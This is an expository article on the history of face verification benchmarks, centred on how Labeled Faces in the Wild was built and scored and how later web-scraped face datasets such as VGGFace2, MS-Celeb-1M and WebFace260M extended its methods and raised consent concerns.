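Naming the faces in crowded pictures stayed difficult long after face recognition had improved. In *Weakly Supervised Face Naming with Symmetry-Enhanced Contrastive Loss*, Qu, Tuytelaars and Moens (2022) used a neural network already trained on another dataset to tell faces apart. On 10,976 captioned news pictures from LFW, 77.9% of the links their method made between faces and names were correct, and it found 86.2% of the true links. It made no mistakes on pictures with one face and one name, but Qu and colleagues had removed the pictures where the name didn't match the face, so the only possible mistake was to leave a face unnamed. On pictures with at least two faces, a simpler version of the method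 got only 64% of its links right.

Newer models can sometimes name a face without a caption, because they have already learned what many well-known people look like. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model trained on images and their accompanying text, picked the right name from a list of 500 for 88.7% of faces, compared with 0.2% for guessing. *Beyond Artificial Misalignment* (2025) still uses the names in a news text, but has a vision-language model identify which of those people, if any, is in the picture. Neither approach is likely to help much with somebody like Dr Nikola, who was in the news only once.

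### Using the names as truth

At 78% accuracy, about 6,700 of the 30,281 faces have the wrong label. The 78% also includes faces that the program correctly left unnamed, so it is not quite the share of assigned names that are right. Berg and colleagues don't report that share. In the test by Guillaumin and colleagues on 14,827 faces, 73% of assigned names were right, compared with an overall accuracy of 74%.

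Label noise on this scale would ruin a verification benchmark. Suppose 78% of the faces under each name are labelled correctly and the errors are independent. Two faces drawn from the same name would then both be correct only 61% of the time. A perfect system would seem to fail on up to 39% of these "genuine" pairs, and nobody could tell it from a mediocre one by its score. The noise would affect impostor pairs much less, because two faces filed under different names usually do show different people.

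The real mistakes are not independent, which sometimes helps. Some groups of faces consistently show one person under another's name, as happened with President Daniel Arap Moi of Kenya. Pairs from such a group still show the same person, and one correction fixes the whole group. But this consistency can also cause errors in software that looks for similar faces. When Berg and colleagues' software searched for different names that belonged to one person, its top seven suggestions included merging President Bush with General Richard Myers and with "United Nations". Berg and colleagues list only the Myers merger as an error.

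Researchers treated the automatic names as correct. According to Guillaumin and colleagues, Ozkan and Duygulu used the Berkeley method both to select their pictures and to decide which faces were correct. Their counts for Saddam Hussein therefore probably contain some of the errors they were trying to measure, and a more accurate program could have scored lower because its answer differed from a wrong label.

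The Berkeley group could make the labels cleaner by discarding doubtful faces. In the 2004 version, the program dropped names with fewer than three images, then removed faces whose closest neighbours mostly had other names. The group checked samples by hand at several settings:

| Faces kept | Groups of faces | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| 19,355 | 2,357 | 26% |
| 7,901 | 1,510 | 11% |
| 4,545 | 765 | 5.2% |
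| 3,920 | 725 | 7.5% |
| 2,417 | 328 | 6.6% |

Reducing the error rate to about 5% meant discarding more than three-quarters of the faces, and stricter settings did not reduce it further. The discarded faces were the ones that looked least like the person's other pictures. Many had the wrong name, but others were probably correctly named pictures with odd lighting or an unusual expression, which were the reason for collecting news photographs. A person checking names by hand can keep those pictures.

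## How did the collection become a standard test?

In 2007, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Tamara Berg, from the original group, checked the names by hand. For the resulting benchmark, LFW, they also wrote a fixed list of 6,000 pairs of faces and rules for scoring programs on them.

Soon after the Berkeley group published its first paper, other researchers started asking to use the pictures. The collection suited them badly because it had wrong names and repeated pictures, and Huang and colleagues point out that the Berkeley group had never intended it as a test. Researchers therefore made subsets for their own projects, including Ozkan and Duygulu in 2006 and several of the people who later built LFW. Nobody can fairly compare scores on different subsets, which is the problem FERET's organisers had set out to solve a decade earlier.

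### From raw photographs to 13,233 faces

The LFW team ran the Viola–Jones face detector from OpenCV, a free software library, on the raw news photographs. The detector slides a window across the photograph and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it, since eyes, for example, are usually darker than cheeks. It rejects most windows after the first few comparisons, so the search is fast. It then enlarges the window by a fifth and searches again.

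The team chose a common detector on purpose. A working system has to find a face, align it and then recognise it, and they wanted LFW to look like the output of the first stage. A developer whose program does well on LFW can attach it to the same detector and expect it to keep working. The drawback, as Huang and colleagues acknowledged in a 2016 survey of LFW research, is that most of the faces are within 20 degrees of frontal.

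Someone then looked at each detection and threw out the ones that weren't faces. The team also dropped any face they couldn't name from the caption or general knowledge. They don't say how many they removed, but the naming rule favours people who were famous or clearly identified in the caption.

The team removed duplicate pictures, counting two as duplicates if both seemed to come from the same original photograph. Requiring every pixel to match would have missed many copies that had been cropped, rescaled or recompressed. When two photographers had caught a celebrity at almost the same moment from slightly different angles, the team kept both pictures.

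Huang and colleagues had considered keeping the duplicates, since people see the same picture repeatedly in advertisements. But they decided that repeats might make some programs overfit, learning particular pictures instead of what distinguishes one face from another. Duplicates would also be easier for users to add than to remove. The team removed them by eye and missed some.

They also named the faces by hand, using the captions as a guide. They had to treat "Bob McNamara" and "Robert McNamara" as one person and keep the two Presidents Bush separate. The team used the most common form of each name and put the family name first in Chinese names, as in "Hu Jintao", but LFW still lists one person as both "Wang Nan" and "Nan Wang".

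Next, a program enlarged the detector's box to 2.2 times its width and height to include the whole head. It filled any area beyond the edge of the photograph with black and resized the result to 250 by 250 pixels. The original box is about 114 pixels wide in the finished image and covers about a fifth of it. The rest is hair, clothes, background and sometimes other people. The label refers to the face that contains the central pixel.

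This left 13,233 images of 5,749 people, 1,680 of whom have two or more images. LFW has fewer than half as many images as Faces in the Wild, but nearly twice as many people as the Berkeley group estimated for its collection. Huang and colleagues published the distribution in 2008:

| Images per person | People | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,069 | 4,069 |
| 2–5 | 1,369 | 3,739 |
| 6–10 | 168 | 1,251 |
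| 11–20 | 86 | 1,251 |
| 21–30 | 25 | 613 |
| 31–80 | 27 | 1,170 |
| More than 80 | 5 | 1,140 |

The first row of the table lists 4,096 images, but that must be a slip for 4,069, which makes the column add up to 13,233. George W. Bush alone has 530 images, according to *Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW)*, the University of Massachusetts Amherst instructions that came with the download.

### Drawing the pairs

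The sixth and last step was to draw the pairs. For each genuine pair (labeled "matched" in the LFW files), a program picked a person at random from those with at least two images, then picked two of that person's images. For each impostor pair ("mismatched"), it picked two people at random and one image of each. If a pair had already come up, the program drew again.

Because the program picked people first, Bush doesn't dominate the test, even though his 530 images could form 140,185 different pairs. People with many images still supply more of the genuine pairs than people with two. The team split the dataset into ten parts for the main test, and each part needs 300 different genuine pairs but has only about 168 people with two or more images. Someone with two images can supply only one pair, so people with more images have to supply the rest. The 4,069 people with one image can appear only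 in impostor pairs.

### Two views of the data

The LFW team divided the data in two ways. View 1 is for development, and researchers can use it as often as they like. It has 1,100 genuine and 1,100 impostor pairs for training and 500 of each for testing. View 2 is for the score researchers publish, and ideally they use it only once.

For View 2, the team randomly assigned each person to one of ten sets, or folds. Each fold has 300 genuine and 300 impostor pairs, according to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's instructions. The total of 6,000 pairs matches the figure Huang and colleagues reported in 2008. A researcher trains a program on nine folds and tests it on the tenth, then repeats the process from scratch until each fold has served as the test. The threshold also has to come from the training data.

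No person belongs to more than one fold, so a program trained only on LFW has seen no pictures of either person in a test pair. Learning to recognize particular people, such as Colin Powell, won't help it. It has to learn how pictures of the same person tend to differ, and how those differences compare with the ones between pictures of different people. It must also judge each pair separately, so it can't look for groups of similar faces across the whole test or infer that a picture which matches one person can't match another.

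View 1 and View 2 overlap. The team drew each from the whole dataset because they thought it too small to divide further. They realised that a program could store the View 1 pairs and look up the answers during View 2. They thought this unlikely by accident, because memorised pictures are no help on View 1's test, which uses people who aren't in its training set. They expected the bias from the overlap to be very small in most cases.

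The overlap between View 1 and View 2 may be considerable. The known labelling errors that Huang and colleagues list on the LFW website include seven genuine pairs in View 2 with the wrong label, and five of those also occur in View 1. Seven is a tiny sample, but a large overlap would make sense, since two images of a person make only one genuine pair. A researcher who tunes a program on View 1 is therefore tuning it partly on the final test.

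Researchers also had to state whether they used restricted or unrestricted training. For example, one genuine training pair might be Bush's 10th and 12th images, and another his 42nd and 50th. In restricted training, the program receives only the information that each pair matches, not the name, so it has no simple way to pair the 10th image with the 42nd. In unrestricted training, it also receives the names and can form as many extra pairs as the images allow. Nine folds supply 2,700 genuine pairs under the restricted method, a small fraction of the number Bush's images alone could add under the unrestricted one.

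The guidance on those extra pairs is inconsistent. Huang and colleagues told researchers in 2007 to form them only within a fold, but the University of Massachusetts Amherst's instructions allow impostor pairs that combine people from different training folds.

In 2008, the team added a one-to-many test with the 158 people who had at least ten images. They used 38 people for development and 120 for reporting results. The eigenface method named 12.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.8% for guessing, and it never gave a right answer for half of the 120 people. This test seems to have had little lasting influence. In the 2016 survey, Huang and colleagues describe LFW as having focused exclusively on verification.

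### Turning ten folds into one score

The team asked researchers to report at least two numbers, the mean accuracy over the ten folds and its standard error. If pᵢ is the percentage of pairs that the program gets right on fold i, the formulas are:

mean accuracy: μ̂ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) ÷ 10

standard deviation: σ̂ = √[Σ(pᵢ − μ̂)² ÷ 9]

standard error: SE = σ̂ ÷ √10

Here they are at work on ten invented scores:

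| Fold | Correct out of 600 | Score (%) | Difference from mean | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 504 | 84.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 519 | 86.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 510 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 501 | 83.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 522 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 513 | 85.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 507 | 84.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 516 | 86.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 495 | 82.5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
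| 10 | 513 | 85.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The scores add up to 850, so the mean is 85%. The squared differences from the mean add up to 17.5, so the standard deviation is √(17.5 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.39 and the standard error is 1.39 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.44. The researcher would report 85.00 ± 0.44%.

The standard error estimates how far the mean would typically move if the researcher repeated the test with new pairs of the same kind. With 6,000 pairs and 85% accuracy, chance alone should produce a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points (the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 6,000), so these invented folds vary about as much as expected by chance. Huang and colleagues warn that the formula may give too small a figure because the ten training sets overlap, with any two sharing eight folds.

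The first published results used this format. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, and Huang and colleagues reported 60.02 ± 0.79% for eigenfaces. A method by Eric Nowak and Frédéric Jurie, which Huang's team considered the best available, scored 72.45 ± 0.40% on the original images and 73.33 ± 0.60% on aligned copies. Huang's team judged the gain from alignment not statistically significant because the two ranges overlap. Both runs used the same 6,000 pairs, so counting the pairs that only one run got right would have been a more sensitive comparison. Readers can't make that comparison from the mean and standard error alone.

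### Why publish the test?

Anyone could download the 6,000 test pairs along with the answers. Huang and colleagues agreed with the organisers of the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, an earlier programme of evaluations, that the best way to stop developers from fitting their programs to the test pictures is to keep those pictures hidden. They published the pairs anyway for "practical reasons", which they don't explain. Somebody has to run a hidden test, possibly for years. According to the 2016 survey, the team also wanted low barriers to entry and results that other researchers could easily replicate, and a public test serves both aims. They hoped that clear rules would limit fitting to the test pictures, and that the size and difficulty of the dataset might help.

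Scores on a public test can drift upwards without anybody cheating. Suppose a researcher tests 20 versions of a program on View 2, and all have a true accuracy of 85%. Chance moves each score by about 0.46 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best score will on average be nearly 0.9 points too high. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Something similar happens across a field when researchers publish the ideas that raised their scores and drop the rest. By the time of the 2016 survey, more than 50 papers had improved on the benchmark in some respect.

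### The 2014 rules on outside data

The LFW team had assumed that researchers would train only on LFW. Many brought in other data. Some used eye detectors or alignment software that had learned from other photographs, and some trained on additional pairs of faces. At first the team sorted the restricted results by whether they involved outside data. They soon made a separate category for researchers who used it only to align faces. In May 2014, Huang and colleagues replaced this arrangement with six categories:

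| Category | Same/different labels in LFW | Names in LFW | Outside images | Outside identity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | no | no | yes | no |
| Image-restricted, no outside data | yes | no | no | no |
| Unrestricted, no outside data | yes | yes | no | no |
| Image-restricted, label-free outside data | yes | no | yes | no |
| Unrestricted, label-free outside data | yes | yes | yes | no |
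| Unrestricted, labelled outside data | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Label-free" refers only to identity. Researchers in those categories may use outside pictures with other labels, such as marked eyes, but nothing that reveals whether two pictures show the same person. They may not use even an unlabelled film, because a program can follow a face from frame to frame and collect pairs of pictures of the same person. There is no restricted category with labelled outside data, because withholding the names in LFW makes little difference once a program has plenty of names from elsewhere.

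A program in the unsupervised category trains without same/different labels, so it has no legitimate way to choose a threshold. It also may not use the fact that half the pairs match. The 2014 rules therefore score it by the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a random genuine pair gets a higher similarity score than a random impostor pair. If three genuine pairs score 90, 70 and 50, and three impostor pairs score 60, 40 and 20, the genuine pair scores higher in eight of the nine comparisons, and the AUC is 0.89.

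The choice of image files can also change the category. The LFW website offers "funneled" copies, which a program aligned by making the images more like one another. That program was trained only on LFW images, so researchers can use these copies without declaring outside data. They must declare it if they use LFW-a, another aligned set, because the software that aligned those images was trained on other pictures.

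In all six categories, researchers may not align or mark the test images by hand, and may not train on anybody who appears in the test. The team relied on researchers to declare what they had used. If a paper was unclear, the team would ask its authors, list the result in the most permissive category or leave it out. Huang and colleagues do not describe checking the outside data themselves, and they could hardly have checked a company's private photographs.

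Programs that use outside data score higher, but Huang and colleagues defend the stricter categories in the survey. They argue that when everyone trains on the same pictures, a better score must come from the method and not the data. Even some very simple methods approach the best possible accuracy with enough examples, so they are more interested in how many examples a method needs, which matters for problems where data is scarce. This is a good reason for researchers to keep the categories, though it will matter less to somebody who only wants the most accurate system.

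### Six wrong pairs, or seven?

On the website, Huang and colleagues state that View 2 has six pairs wrongly labelled as the same person, but they list seven. Three are in fold 1, three in fold 5 and one in fold 7. Two of the errors arose because the team had filed two different men under the name Jim O'Brien. Another pairs an Elisabeth Schumacher with an Elizabeth Schumacher. In the fold 7 pair, both pictures are labelled as the actress Debra Messing, but the second shows Ruve Robertson.

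The total is probably out of date. In September 2015, Huang and colleagues gave a total of five and listed five. The site's change log records one more wrong pair in March 2017 and another in January 2018, so somebody apparently updated the total the first time and forgot to the second time.

The team left the errors in and asked users not to correct them, because earlier programs had been tested against the same wrong answers. A program that judged every pair correctly would still score 99.88%, with 5,993 of the 6,000 pairs marked right. But the seven wrong answers are only the ones people have noticed. The site also lists more than a dozen other naming mistakes that don't affect any answers in View 2.

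### Adoption

The website's results page opened in January 2008 with Nowak and Jurie's method. A researcher could download all the images in one 173-megabyte file, test a method on the fixed pairs and compare its score with everyone else's. By 2019, other works had cited LFW more than 3,700 times, and Google and Facebook had used it to test their systems, according to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *CICS Professor Erik Learned-Miller Receives Mark Everingham Award*. The award was for service to computer vision research, and its citation in the IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's *For Contributions to the Computer Vision Community* credits LFW with helping to move the field towards "more uncontrolled and real-world face recognition". Learned-Miller, one of LFW's makers, responded that its role as a challenge was largely over because it had become too easy for many programs.

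PyTorch, a widely used software library for machine learning, still supports LFW and uses the ten folds by default. But the automatic download no longer works, and PyTorch's *LFWPairs* directs users to a copy on Kaggle, a site for sharing data.

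## What did later face datasets take over from it?

Later dataset builders mostly kept the Berkeley group's approach of taking photographs that others had put online, finding the faces with a detector, and naming them from text attached to the pictures. They changed where that text came from, went from thousands of people to millions, and left more of the checking to recognition models. None of the datasets below reused the Berkeley photographs, and their makers usually compared them with LFW, not Faces in the Wild. Some of these makers would probably have thought of collecting famous faces from the web anyway.

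### From captions to search engines

Hasan and Pal stayed closest to the original method in *Experiments on Visual Information Extraction with the Faces of Wikipedia*. They downloaded 214,869 images from Wikipedia's biographies of living people and wrote a program to decide which faces belonged to the subject of each page. A text-only baseline was 66% accurate and an image-only baseline was 63% accurate. The full program, which combined captions, file names and comparisons between faces, reached 77%.

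*Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2014) describes CASIA-WebFace, a dataset from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that required matching names to faces, much as the news captions had. Yi and colleagues took the pictures from IMDb, a film website where each celebrity has a main photo and a gallery of name-tagged pictures. One sample picture has three faces and only two names. Unlike the Berkeley group, they had a main photo that usually showed only the right person, and they already had a trained recognition program. They started from the main photo, added gallery pictures with a single face, and matched the remaining faces to the name tags by similarity. Then they looked through the results and deleted mistakes.

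"Learning Face Representation from Scratch", which introduced the CASIA-WebFace dataset, started with 38,423 people and kept 10,575, in 494,414 images. It dropped anyone with fewer than 15 images. It also removed 1,043 people whose names occur in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), because the dataset was meant for training systems that would then be tested on LFW.

Other teams avoided having to match names to faces by searching for a name in an image search engine and labeling the results with it. Search engines rely partly on the words around a picture, so the names still came from captions and web pages, but a dataset's maker could no longer see which words had produced the match.

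Researchers at Oxford used image searches for people's names to build VGGFace in 2015, collecting 1,000 images for each of 2,622 people. Its successor, *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017), started with 500,000 names from Freebase, a public database of facts. The team downloaded 100 images per name, and annotators kept a name only if about 90% of its images showed one person. The check took three months and left 9,244 names, less than 2% of the list. The team then downloaded 1,400 images per person, including 200 from searches that added "sideview" to the name and 200 from searches that added "very young".

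Search engines tend to put clear frontal portraits first, so Cao and colleagues ran extra searches for the variety they wanted. This departs from the Berkeley group's idea of letting a natural source determine the range of conditions.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) relied on search engines even more heavily in *MS-Celeb-1M*. They retrieved about 100 images for each of 100,000 people and deliberately left the errors in, arguing that ten million images were too many to check by hand and that neural networks tolerate some label noise. Their separate test set was much cleaner because at least two of the researchers judged each of about 30,000 candidate images, which took hundreds of hours. They published the test images of 500 people and withheld those of another 1,000, a precaution the LFW team had decided against.

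The largest of these datasets, WebFace260M, combines a million names from Microsoft's list with three million from IMDb. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) downloaded between 25 and 200 Google results per name, about 266 million images in all. They published both the raw faces and a cleaned set, WebFace42M.

### Who counts as a public figure?

These teams chose public figures partly because the web has many named pictures of them. Guo and colleagues add that police forces may have plenty of labelled faces but cannot share them, whereas a dataset of celebrities can be public. According to Raji and Fried, researchers also kept to public figures as a way of handling privacy.

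As the lists grew, "celebrity" came to cover people few readers would recognise. Guo and colleagues ranked a million people by how many web documents mentioned them. The most famous had over a million mentions, but more than 90% had fewer than 30. The training images cover only the 100,000 most mentioned people, but some of them must have had fewer than 30 mentions, because fewer than 100,000 people on the list had 30 or more. NIST describes the people in IJB-C, a test set from a US intelligence research programme, as "celebrities and Internet personalities". *IARPA Janus Benchmark C*, a page by the research project Exposing.ai, counts activists, artists and journalists among them.

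Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) at the University of Washington wanted photographs of nearly a million different people for *The MegaFace Benchmark* and doubted they could find that many celebrities. They used Flickr, a photo-sharing site, from which Yahoo had released 100 million pictures under Creative Commons licences. These licences let others reuse a picture, but the photographer grants them, not the person pictured. "Wedding" is a common tag on the photographs they used, which suggests that many show private occasions.

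The MegaFace team went through 500,000 Flickr users, taking one photograph from each that contained a face larger than 50 by 50 pixels, then repeated the process. If a photograph had several faces that large, they took them all and assumed they were different people. The Berkeley program relied on the same assumption when it assigned each name to at most one face in a picture. After collecting 1,296,079 faces, the team ran a stricter detector and removed blurry ones, leaving about a million.

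MegaFace tests whether a system can find the right person among strangers, called distractors, whose faces nobody needed to name. Systems that did well on LFW did much worse with a million distractors. The team estimated the number of people at 690,572, based on which faces probably belong to different people.

### What happens without the detector?

Most of these datasets still included only faces that software had detected. Face detection reduced Cao and colleagues' 12.94 million downloaded images to 7.31 million, though many of the discarded images may not have contained a face. Zhu and colleagues kept only the largest face in each picture. Like the Berkeley group's size limit, this favours the person the photographer was aiming at.

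Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, argued that this filter had distorted the field's view of its progress. Systems had become very accurate on faces that a common detector could find, but their accuracy on other faces was unknown. So the team built IJB-A, a test set of 500 people, without using a detector to select the faces.

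The IJB-A team chose people from many parts of the world and searched for Creative Commons pictures and videos of each. At least five paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, drew boxes around every face in an image. Workers then compared the image with a clear reference picture of the person and picked out that person's box. They also marked the eyes and the base of the nose, and an analyst checked the result. This took 1,501,267 annotations for 5,712 images and 2,085 videos.

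Klare and colleagues then ran three detectors on the boxed faces to see how many each would find:

| Detector | Faces found at one false detection per 10 images | Faces found at one false detection per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Viola–Jones | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| Dlib, a free software library | 49.7% | 16.5% |
| A detector supplied by the US government | 76.5% | 25.9% |

Viola–Jones, the detector the LFW team had used, missed most of these faces even at the more lenient setting, which shows that it had excluded a large class of faces. The figures don't show what share of ordinary photographs of the named people LFW's method would have missed, because the test included bystanders and about 80% of the boxed faces came from video frames. Klare and colleagues also found that a recognition system couldn't process many of the new images because only one eye was visible.

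The enlarged IJB-B covers 1,845 people. In *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset*, Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues took 10,000 names from Freebase, with 500 women and 500 men from each of ten regions. They prioritized people with the most Creative Commons videos on YouTube, then searched Google and Yahoo for pictures. They also added 10,044 pictures without faces, since most surveillance footage has none.

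Drawing face boxes by hand removed one filter on which faces entered a dataset, but others remained. Every person in IJB-A and IJB-B still has named pictures that someone could find by searching, and the IJB-A team discarded faces smaller than 36 pixels because they contained too little information to identify anyone. A security camera may record many faces that small.

A better detector can also bring more poses into a dataset. MegaFace used HeadHunter, which detects profiles well, and more than 197,000 of its roughly one million faces are turned at least 40 degrees to the side.

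The phrase "in the wild" can hide such differences. Columbia University, which released the PubFig dataset in 2009, says that the dataset's 58,797 images of 200 people come from "completely uncontrolled situations". Whitelam and colleagues list PubFig as having limited variation in pose, because a common detector can find all its faces. Both descriptions can be true, because PubFig's makers chose which pictures to include but had no control over how photographers took them. One of the makers, Alexander Berg, had also worked on Faces in the Wild.

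| Dataset | Source of pictures | Size | Cleaning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in the Wild | Captioned news photographs | 30,281 faces, about 3,000 people | Program chooses among caption names | Studying automatic naming |
| CASIA-WebFace | IMDb galleries | 494,414 images, 10,575 people | Model and name tags, then a manual check | Training |
| VGGFace2 | Google image search | 3.31 million images, 9,131 people | Model, with partial manual checks | Training, with 500 people set aside for testing |
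| MS-Celeb-1M | Search engines | About 10 million images, 100,000 people | None for the training images | Training, with a separate test |
| WebFace42M | Google image search | 42.5 million faces, 2.06 million people | Model only | Training |
| MegaFace | Flickr | About 1 million faces, an estimated 690,572 people | Stricter detector, blurry faces removed | Testing |
| IJB-A | Creative Commons pictures and videos | 5,712 images and 2,085 videos, 500 people | Hand-drawn boxes, checked by an analyst | Testing |

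### The same picture again

Search engines return repeated pictures, much as news sites do, because different websites publish their own copies. Cao and colleagues grouped similar images in VGGFace2 and kept one from each group, which cut the dataset from 6.99 million images to 5.45 million, so about 22% were exact or near duplicates.

Zhu and colleagues removed about 2.2 million faces, or 5% of those remaining at that stage, because a recognition model scored them as almost identical to another face of the same person. Because this method compares faces rather than whole pictures, it may also delete one of two photographs taken moments apart, where the LFW team would have kept both.

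VGGFace was released as a list of web links rather than images, which led to an unusual kind of duplicate. Some websites had replaced missing pictures with a placeholder image, which then appeared under many people's names. *Face Clustering* (2017) reports that only 2.2 million of the 2.6 million pictures were still available. Removing exact duplicates left 1.7 million.

### When a model cleans its own training data

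Checking names by hand becomes impractical at this scale. Zhu and colleagues cite IMDB-Face, for which 50 annotators worked for a month to produce 1.7 million clean images. At that rate, the same team would have needed about two years to produce the 42.5 million images in WebFace42M.

Their alternative uses no human checkers. In the longer version of *WebFace260M*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out the procedure:

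1. Train a "teacher" model on MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.
2. Use the teacher to compute an embedding for every face filed under a name. Group similar faces, and keep only the largest group if it has at least three faces.
3. Average the embeddings under each name and compare the averages, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Merge two names that score above 0.7. If they score between 0.5 and 0.7, delete the one with fewer faces.
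4. Train a "student" model on the faces that are left, make it the new teacher, and go back to the original 260.9 million faces.

Zhu and colleagues went through the data three times, requiring faces in a group to be more alike each time. In the last round, step 2 kept 58.2 million faces and step 3 reduced them to 46.2 million. Removing duplicates and people who seemed to be in common test sets left 42.5 million, about 16% of the original faces. (The removal of test subjects was incomplete: Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, still flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C as present.)

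The weakness is in step 2, because a model can't distinguish a wrong face from a right one that it fails to recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search for an actress returns 25 faces. Fourteen show her from the front, three show her in profile, two show her as a child, and six show her husband. The model scores the frontal pictures as similar to one another, but scores the profile and childhood pictures as unlike them. It therefore keeps the 14 frontal pictures and discards the other five pictures of her along with the six of her husband.

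The cleaning has removed five of her 19 genuine pictures, the ones a new model could have learned most from, but it looks perfect because all the remaining labels are correct. The student model learns from the frontal pictures but not how to match them to her profile, and it then becomes the teacher. The Berkeley group's software had a similar bias when it discarded faces whose closest neighbours mostly had other names.

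Some features of the procedure reduce this risk. The grouping program can link faces in a chain, so a three-quarter view that resembles both a frontal picture and a profile may keep all three in one group. Each round also starts from the original faces, so a better model may recover faces that an earlier one rejected. But Zhu and colleagues made the grouping stricter as the models improved, and the number of faces that passed step 2 fell from 61.8 million in the first round to 58.2 million in the third. Those totals can't show whether the later models recovered any difficult faces.

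Step 3 can remove people who are hard to tell apart, as well as difficult pictures. Many of the names it merges or deletes are duplicates, such as "Will I Am" and "William James Adams" in VGGFace2's list. But two sisters might also score between 0.5 and 0.7. The program would then delete the one with fewer pictures, so the next model wouldn't be trained to tell them apart.

Nobody has published how many of the discarded faces had the right name, so it's unclear how much this matters. Zhu and colleagues estimate from a sample that fewer than 10% of the faces they kept have the wrong name. They say that most correct faces survived, and show examples, but give no estimate. They rejected a large number of faces, but a search for an obscure person may return mostly pictures of other people, so many of those rejections may have been correct.

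The cleaned data is clearly useful. On Zhu and colleagues' own test set, with the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000 impostor pairs, a network trained on MS1MV2 failed to match 9.88% of same-person pairs, while the same network trained on WebFace42M failed to match 2.98%. But WebFace42M is about seven times as large, so its size may have made up for whatever the cleaning lost.

Cao and colleagues used human checkers more selectively for VGGFace2. They first removed faces that a model scored below 0.5, then divided the rest into high, middle and low scores. If a person's high-scoring pictures were clean, annotators checked only the low-scoring ones. The researchers then retrained the model on the checked pictures and used it to filter the middle group. Because annotators concentrated on low-scoring pictures, they could keep an unusual picture of the right person. They could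 not do this for pictures that had scored below 0.5, although Cao and colleagues had chosen that cut-off after looking through the pictures of 500 people.

### A survey of 133 datasets

Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, covering 145 million images and 17.7 million people. They included only collections of ordinary still photographs that they could find online, leaving out video, 3-D scans and drawings. They compared the datasets' sizes, sources, tasks and documentation across four periods, divided by FERET, LFW and Facebook's 2014 DeepFace model.

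| Period | Datasets | Average images | Average people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996–2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007–2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 4,078 |
| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

The growth is real, but the averages are rough. The table accounts for only 120 of the 133 datasets, and some of its figures are inconsistent. The five early datasets average 2,032 images, or 10,160 in total, but Raji and Fried list the largest as having 14,126. The averages also imply about 3.4 million people across the 45 recent datasets, but one NIST collection from that period has 14.4 million. That collection alone supplies 81% of the people in the survey, so the 17.7 million total is a poor measure of how many people's images researchers had taken from the web.

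A few huge datasets also pull the averages up. Without the largest, which has 50 million images, the average after 2014 would fall from 2.6 million to about 1.5 million. WebFace260M, released after the survey ended, has more faces than the survey's total for all 133 datasets.

Raji and Fried also wrongly give the number of people in LFW as 1,680, which counts only those with at least two images. The dataset has 5,749 people.

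Raji and Fried's survey found that papers about early photo shoots often said the people pictured had given informed consent. NIST's 2000 evaluation, for instance, used unpaid volunteers briefed by the organisers. Raji and Fried argue that once researchers began collecting images from the web, they could no longer manage to obtain consent, record who was in the pictures or maintain quality. Some researchers restricted access or shared links instead of images. Others took little care. To add younger faces to LFW+, an extension of LFW, for example, researchers searched Google for words such as "baby" and "teenager". Raji and Fried write that datasets that include children in this way rarely involve even the parents' consent.

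Documentation was poor too. Many dataset makers didn't explain where their images came from or how they had collected them, and the number of images on a dataset's website sometimes differed from the number in the paper. Published counts for VGGFace also disagree. Cao and colleagues give 2.6 million images, or 800,000 in a version that annotators had cleaned, while Whitelam and colleagues list 982,803. The discrepancy for PubFig is easier to explain, because Columbia removed 679 bad images in 2010 and Hasan and Pal were still listing the old total of 59,476 four years later.

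## What does a near-perfect score show?

*Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen leading public face recognition models on LFW, and they scored between 99.73% and 99.82%. These scores show that a program can nearly always tell one randomly chosen person in the news from another. They show much less about how well it handles look-alikes, old photographs or a gallery of a million people, and they can't show which of the fifteen models is best.

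### From 72% to 99.8%

In 2008, Nowak and Jurie's method got 72% of the pairs right. In *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition*, Taigman and Wolf (2011) ran the engine of face.com, a commercial recognition service, on LFW without tuning it to the benchmark. It scored 91.3%. It also separated the two basketball coaches named Jim O'Brien so clearly that it exposed one of the errors in LFW's labels.

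The best-known jump in accuracy came from Facebook. The published version of *DeepFace* (2014) reports 97.35%, while an earlier draft by Taigman, Yang and colleagues gives 97.25%, a difference of six pairs. DeepFace locates 67 points on a face, fits a generic 3-D head shape to them and uses the fit to rotate the image of the face to a frontal view. A nine-layer neural network then computes the embedding. Taigman and colleagues trained it on 4.4 million labelled photographs of 4,030 people from a social network.

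The 3-D alignment and the network both contributed to the accuracy. A single network with 3-D alignment scored 95.92% without any training on LFW, compared with 94.3% with 2-D alignment and 87.9% with no alignment. When a simple older classifier replaced the network but the 3-D alignment was kept, accuracy was 91.4%.

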